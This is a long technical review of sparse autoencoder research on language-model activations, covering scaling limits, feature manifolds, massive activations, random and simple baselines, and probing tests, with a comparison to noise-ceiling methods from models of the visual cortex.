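Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, tested whether the shape of the activations predicts how well SAEs scale, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. At each layer, they used the distances between neighbouring activations to estimate the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary locally. To measure curvature, they compared how well the same number of straight directions fits each activation's 30 nearest neighbours and its 200 nearest. The fit is equally good for both groups on a flat surface but worse for the larger group on a curved one.

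Most layers had only two SAE widths in common, too few to distinguish an error floor from a slow power-law decline. Zaher and colleagues therefore fitted a slope without a floor at every layer, and a power law with a floor at the six layers with enough widths. Curvature alone accounted for 98 percent of the variation in slope between layers in the smaller model and 93 percent in the larger one.

Those figures are less impressive than they look, because slope and curvature both change smoothly with depth, and almost any other quantity that changes smoothly with depth would fit well too. In a harder test, Zaher and colleagues left out a block of consecutive layers and the layer on each side of it, fitted their formulas to the rest, and predicted the slopes in the block. Curvature and intrinsic dimension together explained 83 percent of the variation in one model and 96 percent in the other.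 The best formula using depth alone explained 18 percent in the larger model, and in the smaller one every such formula did worse than guessing the average.

However, when they first fitted a flexible curve in depth to all the layers, geometry predicted none of the remaining variation. Geometry and depth describe nearly the same pattern in these models. The test on omitted layers favours geometry, but it does not show that curvature causes the slow scaling.

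Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension also had higher fitted floors. With three layers in each of the two models, that agreement would occur by chance one time in 36. The slopes at the smaller model's three layers are more informative. The exponent falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rises if the formula has no floor, but stays between 0.38 and 0.40 if it has one. The more curved layers thus appear to improve more slowly because a larger share of their error is floor, while the reducible part shrinks at almost the same rate.

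These floors are uncertain because undertrained wide dictionaries can create an apparent floor. The Gemma Scope SAEs with 1 million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, about a quarter of what Gao and colleagues' rule for convergence would require. Zaher and colleagues also discarded 19 of the 212 points at these layers before fitting. Some had errors that rose with width, and others showed implausible rates of improvement, including rates that increased with width. Removing such points makes sense if the law has the right form, but improvement would also speed up at the end of a stall.

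To separate curvature from dimension, they made 150 artificial surfaces with 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space and varied the curvature independently, leaving 13 surfaces flat. They trained TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents on each surface at five widths, from 256 to 4,096, with the same stopping rule. They based the main comparison on the 113 curved surfaces with at least 7 dimensions, since 32 latents are enough to capture the bends of surfaces with fewer dimensions.

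| What varies between surfaces | Share explained by intrinsic dimension alone | Share explained by curvature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of improvement with width | 82% | 9% |
| Error at the largest width | 23% | 51% |

Intrinsic dimension mainly affected how fast the error fell, and curvature mainly affected how much remained at 4,096 latents. The autoencoders rebuilt the flat surfaces almost perfectly, with errors below 0.002 percent. This is the strongest evidence that curvature can limit an SAE's reconstruction, because nothing else changes with curvature here.

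The error at 4,096 latents is still not a floor, as Zaher and colleagues acknowledge. They conclude that nobody has tested whether the residual would persist at unlimited width in real models. In an appendix, they also argue that, with few active latents, curvature leaves an error even when the dictionary is infinite. This is hard to accept, because as latents become denser, each has a shorter stretch to cover and the second-order gap shrinks towards zero. In Gao and colleagues' extreme case of one latent per activation, no error would remain. Curvature more plausibly makes improvement extremely slow, which in 20 dimensions could look like a floor at any practical width.

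### When extra latents go to patches

Tiling reduces the error, but it may be a poor use of latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models an SAE as a fixed number of latents divided among concepts. A concept with a single direction needs one latent, while a feature manifold (a concept whose values lie along a circle or a higher-dimensional surface) can use many.

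Suppose a feature manifold is present on a tenth of all tokens, and one more patch would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001. This would reduce the average loss by 0.0001. A latent for a new concept might reduce the loss by nearly 1 wherever the concept occurs, but if it occurs on one token in 20,000, the average loss falls by only 0.00005. Training that minimises the average loss therefore favours the patch over the new concept.

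In the general model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a concept with n latents is proportional to n^−β. A large α means that later concepts are much rarer, and a small β means that patches keep giving small gains for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts the SAE finds grows in proportion to its width, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

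N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times wider finds about five times as many concepts. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of concepts found. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold, with β far below α, and an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million concepts.

Under these conditions, the reconstruction error would keep falling along a smooth power law while most of the new latents represented concepts the SAE already had. The purpose of the method is to find concepts, but a scaling curve for the error would not show that the discovery of new ones had slowed.

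The evidence that real SAEs behave this way is weak. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from hollow spheres and found that, for higher-dimensional spheres, performance kept improving up to at least 10,000 latents. But real concepts also vary in strength, which corresponds to points at different distances from the centre. When the researchers added that variation, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, because those latents formed a global solution that made more patches unnecessary.

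Heavy tiling should also leave many latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100, but in the one SAE they looked at closely, these were all dead. Their estimate of α from how often latents are active is less helpful. They report a value of 0.5 to 0.7, but the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative under their own formula. They leave the question open, and describe the result for concepts of varying strength as probably the best argument against the problem.

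### Different dictionaries with the same error

Even a perfect reconstruction may not identify the right dictionary. In many language models, a few entries of the activation take unusually large values on a few tokens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in the middle layers of the models tested, these values caused 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance to lie along one direction, the first principal component.

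An SAE that reconstructs this one direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The distortion varies greatly among public SAEs. In Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the error outside the main direction is typically only 2 to 5 percent higher than the reported error, so the distortion does little to undermine the results above on the shape of the remaining error.

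Delisle and Tan also proved that, when the signal lies along a single direction, infinitely many TopK autoencoders can rebuild it perfectly. Suppose the signal is (1, 0, 0). One dictionary contains the directions (0.5, 0.866, 0) and (0.5, −0.866, 0). With both latents at strength 1, the sideways parts cancel and the sum is (1, 0, 0). Another dictionary uses (0.5, 0, 0.866) and (0.5, 0, −0.866), which have the same sum. Both dictionaries have zero error, but any direction from one has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with any direction from the other. Tilting the directions further from the signal can bring that similarity as close to zero as one likes. The proof covers only this isolated signal and does not show whether whole activations also have equally good but unrelated dictionaries.

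In practice, SAEs trained from different random starting points rebuilt the main direction in different ways. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of GPT-2 SAEs by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The example explains why these latents seem so important. Removing one of the pair leaves nothing to cancel the other's sideways part, so the squared error is 1, the same as if both were removed.

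The training objective causes the problem. TopK limits how many latents are active but does not penalize their strength, so a tilted pair does as well as a single latent pointing in the right direction. The older penalty on the sum of strengths would be 2 for the pair and 1 for the single latent. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty of this kind to TopK on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1 percent, so an error curve could not have shown either the problem or its solution.

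### Which designs could remove these limits

A wider dictionary can supply missing concepts, but it does not help with massive activations. When Delisle and Tan doubled the width of their GPT-2 dictionaries, the typical number of latents used to rebuild the main direction remained 64. Their main fix is to remove that direction from the activations before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside the main direction fell by 33.9 percent.

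In the other models, that error fell by less than 5 percent. Massive activations therefore explain why some dictionaries disagree and why some scores are too high, but they account for little of the remaining error in most models. The repair also leaves many ordinary latents unstable. With or without the repair, only 44 to 68 percent of the dictionary's latents recurred in another run.

Engels and colleagues suggested a similar repair, which gives SAEs a dense side channel, a small set of directions that are always available and do not count towards sparsity. Delisle and Tan's version has one such direction. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining error a larger channel would remove, or how much of its content people could interpret.

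Reducing the error from curvature takes a larger change. The simplest is to allow more active latents, but descriptions of the latents then become less accurate. Another is to use a nonlinear decoder. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines the SAE with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives each entry of the code an average value and a spread. An ordinary variational autoencoder fills unneeded entries with random noise, and its decoder learns to ignore those entries for every input. Lu and colleagues multiply each entry by one minus its spread, which silences it only on the inputs that don't need it, so different inputs can use different entries.

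Lu and colleagues proved that the best possible solutions for their model recover certain kinds of data spread over several manifolds, though training may not find those solutions. In experiments, they obtained sparser codes for language-model activations without a higher reconstruction error.

Zaher and colleagues propose going further, with dictionaries whose directions change from place to place on the manifold, like the separate maps in an atlas, but they have not built one. Such a design could follow a curve without hundreds of active latents. However, it would give up the fixed direction that each latent has in an ordinary SAE, which researchers can inspect, strengthen or remove in the same way for every input. If the direction depends on the input, they also have to explain how it changes.

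The dense part is the part most likely to limit the whole approach, since by definition it has no sparse description. If it is noise, no method can explain it, and the relevant comparison is neuroscience's noise ceiling, the largest share of a measurement that any model could predict. If it has another kind of structure, a different method might find it. In either case, a large enough dense side channel could bring the reconstruction error to zero, but only by copying that part of the activation without explaining it.

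## Measuring how much can be explained: models of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists faced the same question about the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first part of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. By the early 2000s they had studied it for about 40 years and largely agreed on a model of its neurons. The model predicted the neurons' responses to bars and stripes on a screen well, but did poorly with natural scenes. Researchers disagreed about whether it needed a few additions or a replacement, and they had to work out how much of a neuron's response any model could predict.

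### The standard model

The standard model treats a neuron as a linear filter followed by a nonlinearity:

r = f(w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …)

Each I is the brightness of one point in the image, each w is a weight, and r is the neuron's firing rate, which is how often it produces an electrical pulse (a spike). The sum is large when the image resembles the pattern of weights. The function f might set negative sums to zero and square the rest.

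Simple cells, one type of V1 neuron, have filters made of long light and dark stripes, so they respond to edges at a particular angle and place. Complex cells respond to a bar at the right angle whether it is light or dark. The model reproduces this by squaring the outputs of two filters, one shifted relative to the other, and adding the squares. Some versions also divide the result by the activity of neighbouring neurons, which explains why responses level off at high contrast.

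*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) proposed a strict test for such models. Researchers could claim to know what the visual system does once they could predict its response to any image, including natural ones. A model combining a filter and a nonlinearity explained 81 percent of the variance in one retinal cell's response to a flickering spot, but the fit would have worsened quickly if the contrast had changed. In V1, a more elaborate model explained only about 20 percent of the variance in responses to movies that imitated natural viewing.

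### Calculating the noise ceiling

That 20 percent understates the model's success, because a V1 neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. A model given only the image cannot predict this variation, so its score has an upper limit, called the noise ceiling.

To estimate this ceiling, researchers show the same images several times. Suppose each of four images produces four possible spike counts, all equally likely:

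| Image | Spike counts | Average | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5, 7, 9, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 7, 9, 11, 13 | 10 | 8 |

The four counts for each image differ from their average by 1 or 3, so the noise variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. The variance of all 16 counts around their overall average of 7 is 10. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a repeatable variance of 5, so the noise ceiling is 50 percent. Even a perfect model, which would predict the average count for each image, could not explain more than half of the total variance.

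The model in the table gets B and C right but is off by 2 on A and D, which adds an average squared error of 2 to the noise. Its total squared error is therefore 7, and it explains 30 percent of the total variance. Since only 50 percent of the total variance is explainable, the model captures 30/50, or 60 percent, of the explainable variance.

Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, use an equivalent formula:

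share of explainable variance = 1 − (E − N)/(V − N)

where E is the model's mean squared error, N is the noise variance and V is the total variance. In the example, this is 1 − (7 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6.

Real experiments have few repetitions, so N is an estimate. The method also assumes that the repeatable part of the response stays the same throughout the experiment, as *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* explains. If the neuron gradually becomes less responsive, the calculation counts the change as noise. Studies also calculate the ceiling in different ways. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* used the response on each of 20 repetitions to predict the average of the other 19, and took the average success as the ceiling. Percentages from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

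What counts as noise also depends on the model's inputs. *Context Matters* (2012) linked some of the trial-to-trial variation in macaque V1 to the neuron's own recent spikes and to electrical activity in the surrounding tissue. A model given those signals could exceed a ceiling calculated for models that receive only the image.

### The claim that 85 percent of V1 was unexplained

Jack Gallant's 2005 review reported that, after allowing for noise, the best conventional models captured about 40 percent of the explainable variance in V1 responses during natural vision. The 20 percent figure for total variance came from a slightly different model. If both figures described the same model and data, they would imply that about half the variance was repeatable, as in the example above.

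Bruno Olshausen and David Field reached a much lower estimate of what the field understood by also counting the neurons that researchers had missed. Electrodes tend to pick up neurons that fire often. In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimated that experimenters missed 50 to 60 percent of V1 neurons because they fire too rarely, 5 to 10 percent because their signals are too small, and 5 to 10 percent because they don't respond to the images shown. Allowing for overlap, he generously estimated that researchers had adequately sampled 40 percent. Models explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in those neurons' responses. Multiplying the two shares gives 12 to 16 percent, which left roughly 85 percent of V1's function unexplained.

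This calculation assumes that models explain nothing about the missed neurons. If models explained 35 percent of the variance in those neurons too, the gap would be 65 percent. Olshausen also gives the 30 to 40 percent as a share of response variance, and if that variance includes noise, the estimate treats some unpredictable variation as something still to be explained. A survey of the mouse visual cortex at the Allen Institute for Brain Science later gave the sampling argument some support. Saskia de Vries, who led the survey, said in a Technology Networks article that the cells described in earlier studies were a very small fraction of all neurons in the cortex.

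The 85 percent figure combines two problems. Better recording methods could reach the missed neurons, while the poor predictions for well-sampled neurons might require a different model. Olshausen thought the pattern of errors suggested that a different model was needed. In the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the retina to V1, a linear model predicted nearly every burst of activity. Its errors were mainly in the size of the bursts, and correcting for contrast could often fix them. In V1, models missed some bursts entirely and predicted others that didn't happen. He suspected that predicting one neuron's activity would require recording its neighbours at the same time.

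His co-authors were less pessimistic. David Tolhurst thought the failures for simple cells were an irritation to modellers but did not call for a dramatic change of view. Gallant suspected that the model treated changes over time too simply, and expected that a better treatment of timing would improve predictions substantially. The review could not settle this disagreement because apparently nobody had yet combined the known nonlinearities in one model and tested it on complex movies.

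### What neural networks added

Neural networks let researchers test the standard model against a much more flexible class of models. For *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019) recorded from two monkeys while showing them photographs and artificial textures for 60 milliseconds each. They analysed 166 neurons for which at least 15 percent of the variance was repeatable.

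Cadena and colleagues tried two networks. Other researchers had trained the first, VGG-19, to name the objects in photographs. The team passed each image through VGG-19, took the output of one layer, and learned weights that predicted each neuron's response from it. They trained the second network from scratch on the neurons' responses. VGG-19 captured 51.6 percent of the explainable variance and the second network 49.8 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for a model with a single filter and nonlinearity.

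That comparison overstates the networks' advantage, because the standard model also includes complex cells. A large bank of filters with complex-cell terms captured 45.6 percent of the explainable variance, only 6 points less than VGG-19. VGG-19 was therefore a modest improvement over the best older model, and it still left almost half the explainable variance unexplained.

Training on less data helped show what limited each network. VGG-19 did equally well with a fifth of the images, so more images would probably not have helped it. Its features did not match what V1 computes. The network trained from scratch needed all the images to reach its best score, which suggests it had too little data.

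Du and colleagues later showed six mice between 32,440 and 52,868 images each. They also reanalysed Cadena and colleagues' monkey data. The table gives the share of explainable variance that each model captured:

| Model | Monkey V1 | Mouse V1 |
|---|---|---|
| One filter and a nonlinearity | 16% | 31% |
| Bank of filters with complex-cell terms | 46% | Not tested |
| Cadena and colleagues' networks | 50–52% | Not tested |
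| Du and colleagues' two-layer network | 56% | 71% |

The mouse results are the clearest evidence that the simplest form of the standard model had reached a ceiling. Du and colleagues trained the filter model and the two-layer network on the same neurons and images, with the same procedure, and the filter model captured less than half as much. Noise cannot account for the gap because the score already allows for it, and a shortage of images cannot because both models had the same images.

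An earlier study of mouse V1 with about 5,000 training images reported a score of 44 percent. On the new recordings, which had about 30,000 training images and a more sensitive fluorescent marker of neural activity, the baseline network from that study reached 68 percent. Du and colleagues' own network with the same number of layers reached 73 percent. Most of the progress seems to have come from better data rather than a better network, though the two studies recorded different animals and neurons.

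These scores also do not resolve the sampling problem. Du and colleagues recorded 29,608 neurons but analysed only the 14,504 with sufficiently reliable responses. Because the formula treats the effects of ongoing brain activity as noise, a high score does not rule out Olshausen's suspicion that neighbouring neurons matter.

### From still images to a foundation model

The strict test of 2005 required a model to predict responses to any image, but most models predicted responses only to the kind of image they had learned from. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a network for video. The researchers trained its shared core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. They then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse.

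After training only on natural videos, the models also predicted responses to moving dots, flashing dots, noise patterns and still images. The shared core reduced the data needed from each new animal. Models trained on a single mouse needed more than 60 minutes of video to pass a score of 0.65 in every animal, while those with the shared core needed less than 30.

The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, divided by the correlation a perfect model could reach. Squaring it gives roughly the share of explainable variance that the model explains, so a score of 0.65 corresponds to about 42 percent. On recordings from an earlier study, the new network's correlations were 25 to 46 percent higher than those of the previous best model for video. Both models used the same data, so the gain came from the network's design. Still, Wang and colleagues attribute their models'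 overall performance mainly to the amount of training data.

*OmniMouse* (2026) extends the comparison to more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Performance kept improving with more data, but the gains from larger networks levelled off. A group that had varied only network size would have seen a plateau and could have mistaken a shortage of data for a ceiling.

### What carries over to language models

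Researchers can record a language model's activations exactly, and two runs on the same text with the same settings produce the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences. The noise variance is therefore essentially zero and the noise ceiling is 100 percent, so measurement noise doesn't explain a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error. Even the dense part of an activation, which a sparse code misses, is reproducible and reaches later layers.

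The lack of noise also removes a way to measure how much a better model could still gain. Repeated measurements show this in V1, but for an SAE they show only that all the variance is repeatable, not how much of it has a sparse description. Fitted floors are an attempt to estimate that share, but they depend on the choice of formula.

Comparing different classes of model on the same recordings does carry over to SAEs. If another kind of dictionary reconstructed the same activations with less error, and its codes were equally sparse and interpretable, then part of the SAE's error would reflect a limit of the SAE. Olshausen's multiplication can also be applied to SAEs. If an SAE explained 80 percent of the variance, but people could interpret only the latents responsible for half of that, they would understand about 40 percent of the variance.

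The main objection to scoring models by the variance they explain is that better prediction is not the same as understanding. Cadena and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own networks, which are complex and have no concise, intuitive description. Du and colleagues write that "predictive power is not everything" and that simple models are often more useful for understanding neurons.

They responded by starting with an accurate network and removing parts as long as the score stayed almost the same, which left a separate small model for each neuron, all built on the same 16 filters. The second layer needed an average of 32 feature maps (filtered versions of the image) for a mouse neuron and 7 for a monkey neuron. They then used these models to study why some neurons respond similarly to different patches of the same texture. Most of this similarity arose in the last step, where the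 model combines its features across space, instead of building up gradually through the layers as traditional accounts predict.

Du and colleagues could check this simplification because they had started with an accurate network, so any important loss would have lowered the score. If they had started with the filter model, which captured 31 percent of the explainable variance, they would have had a simple description but no way of knowing whether V1 itself was that simple.

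## Comparing a technique with random and simple alternatives

Besides a technique's highest possible score, researchers need to know what it would score if it had learned nothing, because that score is often well above zero. Suppose a method for finding concepts scores 0.60 with a small dictionary and 0.88 with a large one, while random directions score 0.59 and 0.87 with dictionaries of the same sizes. Nearly all of the improvement then came from size, since a larger set of random directions is more likely to include a few that match the concepts by chance.

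A baseline is a simpler or deliberately weakened method that a technique must beat for its result to count. One kind is a random version of the technique, and beating it shows that the technique's score depends on something it learned. Researchers also compare a new technique with simple methods that already do the same job, to find out whether anyone needs the new one.

### Saliency maps of randomised networks

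A saliency map is meant to show which parts of an image mattered most to a neural network's prediction. By 2018 there were many ways to make one, and researchers often judged the maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and remade the maps. This erased what the network had learned, so a map that explained the network should have changed.

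Maps based on plain gradients, which measure how much the prediction changes when each pixel changes, passed the test. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values along the way and gives cleaner pictures, hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in an image.

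However, a tie with a random baseline can also mean that the test is too easy. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network's map may highlight the right place. Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. On this new task, guided backpropagation produced clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. The original result still shows that attractive maps are poor evidence, but it doesn't show that guided backpropagation's maps are unaffected by training.

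### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to SAEs. They began with artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, so its width and sparsity matched the data.

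Korznikov and colleagues compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. To measure recovery, they looked for the latent closest in direction to each true feature.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

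In the harder and more realistic setting, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features while the others recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing most of the features.

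TopK succeeded in the easier setting, so there is no general limit there. All four designs had the same data, width and target sparsity, so the other three must have failed because of their design or training. TopK's 43 percent in the harder setting is more ambiguous. If TopK found the most common features, each one it missed appeared in fewer than about one activation in 1,100. TopK may have needed more examples, in which case it has only stalled, or it may be unable to learn rare features from any amount of data.

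TopK also did best on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial dataset with correlated features. With k at 100, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the other three.

### Freezing parts of the SAE at random

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues restricted the SAEs in three ways. In the frozen decoder, each latent has a fixed random direction, but the encoder can still learn when to activate it. In the frozen encoder, the activation patterns are random, but the SAE learns the directions and can also learn its activation thresholds. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

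They trained all the versions on 500 million tokens' worth of activations from Gemma-2-2B, the smaller Gemma 2 model, with 73,728 latents each. The table shows the results for BatchTopK at layer 12, with about 160 latents active at once:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
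| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy with which the best single latent identifies a concept, such as a person's profession. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French. The interpretability score is the accuracy of predictions about when a latent will activate, based on a language model's description of it. This accuracy was 90 percent for the fully trained SAE and 87 percent for the best frozen version.

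In the headline comparison, the frozen baselines scored 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. This makes the baselines look stronger than they are, because it uses the best frozen version for each score. The soft-frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE on interpretability and editing but not on probing. The frozen decoder was the best baseline on probing but did poorly on editing.

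The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a soft-frozen latent has essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given concept, but a latent that reaches 0.6 has still learned a great deal about that concept.

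Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the more suitable random baseline for both. It did noticeably worse. Only about 30 percent of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, which is 14 points above chance (0.50), compared with 22 points for the trained SAE. Random activation patterns were therefore enough to reach about 60 percent of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy, probably because a few of the 73,728 latents happened to match each concept.

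Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore usually helps, but often by less than the raw scores suggest. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained one. An editing score of 0.5 on that model therefore means very little, because a frozen SAE can score almost as high.

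Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on the technique. They recommend training frozen versions alongside every new design and comparing the two on each score separately.

They also tested TopK on real activations, where its frozen versions scored close to the trained one. They conclude that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact of the simple setup. But they also argue that these scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the right features, so similar scores are little evidence that TopK missed those features.

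### Probing with and without an SAE

A technique can beat random baselines and still be unnecessary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs improve probing, which means training a classifier to detect a property of a text from a model's activations. The test covered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page.

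For each task, they recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text. To build an SAE probe, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, which is a linear probe.

SAE probes might have had an advantage because a few meaningful latents give a classifier fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. But the SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain more information than the activation, and usually contains less.

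Trying many SAEs and reporting the one with the best test result would favour SAEs unfairly. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by selecting, for each task, the method that did best on validation data and then measuring it on separate test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added. The difference in test results is what a practitioner who chooses methods this way would gain from having SAEs.

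With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder by using as few as two training examples or making one class rare. They also flipped up to half of the training labels, in a test that compared just one SAE probe with logistic regression. SAEs did not improve results on average in any of these conditions.

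They did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent did not respond to the French phrase.

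The study also shows how a weak baseline can make a technique look successful. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the probes use each latent's strongest activation anywhere in the text, they beat the baselines on 19.6 percent of a sample of 60 datasets, but the baselines still used only the last token. Once the researchers added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' share of wins dropped to 8.7 percent. In a post about the project, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline.

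They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probing scores rose only slightly from older to newer designs, and the trend was not statistically significant. The newer designs did have lower reconstruction error at the same sparsity, which had looked like steady progress.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of SAEs on one task of practical importance, detecting whether a user is asking a language model for help with something harmful. They wanted a task that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability, and chose one where they expected SAEs to do well.

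The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 of the same kind, and a third set had 3,850 from different sources. All three included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful. The third set used forms of disguise absent from the training data, to test whether a probe had learned to recognise harmful intent or only the surface features of its training examples.

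The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the new kinds of example. Probes that used a single latent were much worse and could not fit even the training data. SAE probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on validation data, but were clearly worse on the new kinds of example. Smith and colleagues had instead expected the linear probe to pick up accidental patterns and the sparse probe to generalise.

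They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. The AUC of these probes was only 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations for familiar data, but 0.048 lower for the new kinds of example. The SAE had therefore discarded information that made little difference on familiar data but more on the new examples.

One possible fault was that the SAEs had learned from general text instead of conversations. Smith and colleagues retrained some from scratch on chat data and trained others further on it. Both helped, but the further training closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Other changes, such as reinitialising some of the latents or including the probe's own training data, made no significant difference.

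The researchers couldn't tell why the rest of the gap remained. As with refusal, the model may not represent harmful intent as a unit, or the SAE may have failed to learn it. The SAE probe may also have chosen misleading latents. Afterwards, the researchers were less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. The linear probe scored 0.999, so an ideal SAE could at best have roughly tied it.

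### Finding things nobody has specified

Linear probes need labelled examples of an already chosen concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful when the concept is unknown, and that nearly all the cases where SAEs do worse than simpler methods are tasks that specify the concept in advance. In steering, for example, a researcher who wants a model to write about a given subject gets better results by asking for it in the prompt than by strengthening an SAE latent.

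Their main example is hypothesis generation, in which researchers look for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as which headlines attract the most clicks. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on text embeddings, selected the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. The descriptions became hypotheses, for instance that headlines about protest attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly, topic modelling, or selecting entries of the embedding without an SAE, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

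Peng and colleagues explain why an unreliable latent does less harm here. Once researchers have put a hypothesis into words, they can check it directly against the texts, without the latent. If a latent misses a third of the headlines about protest, a classifier based on it will make errors, but the latent may still suggest the right hypothesis.

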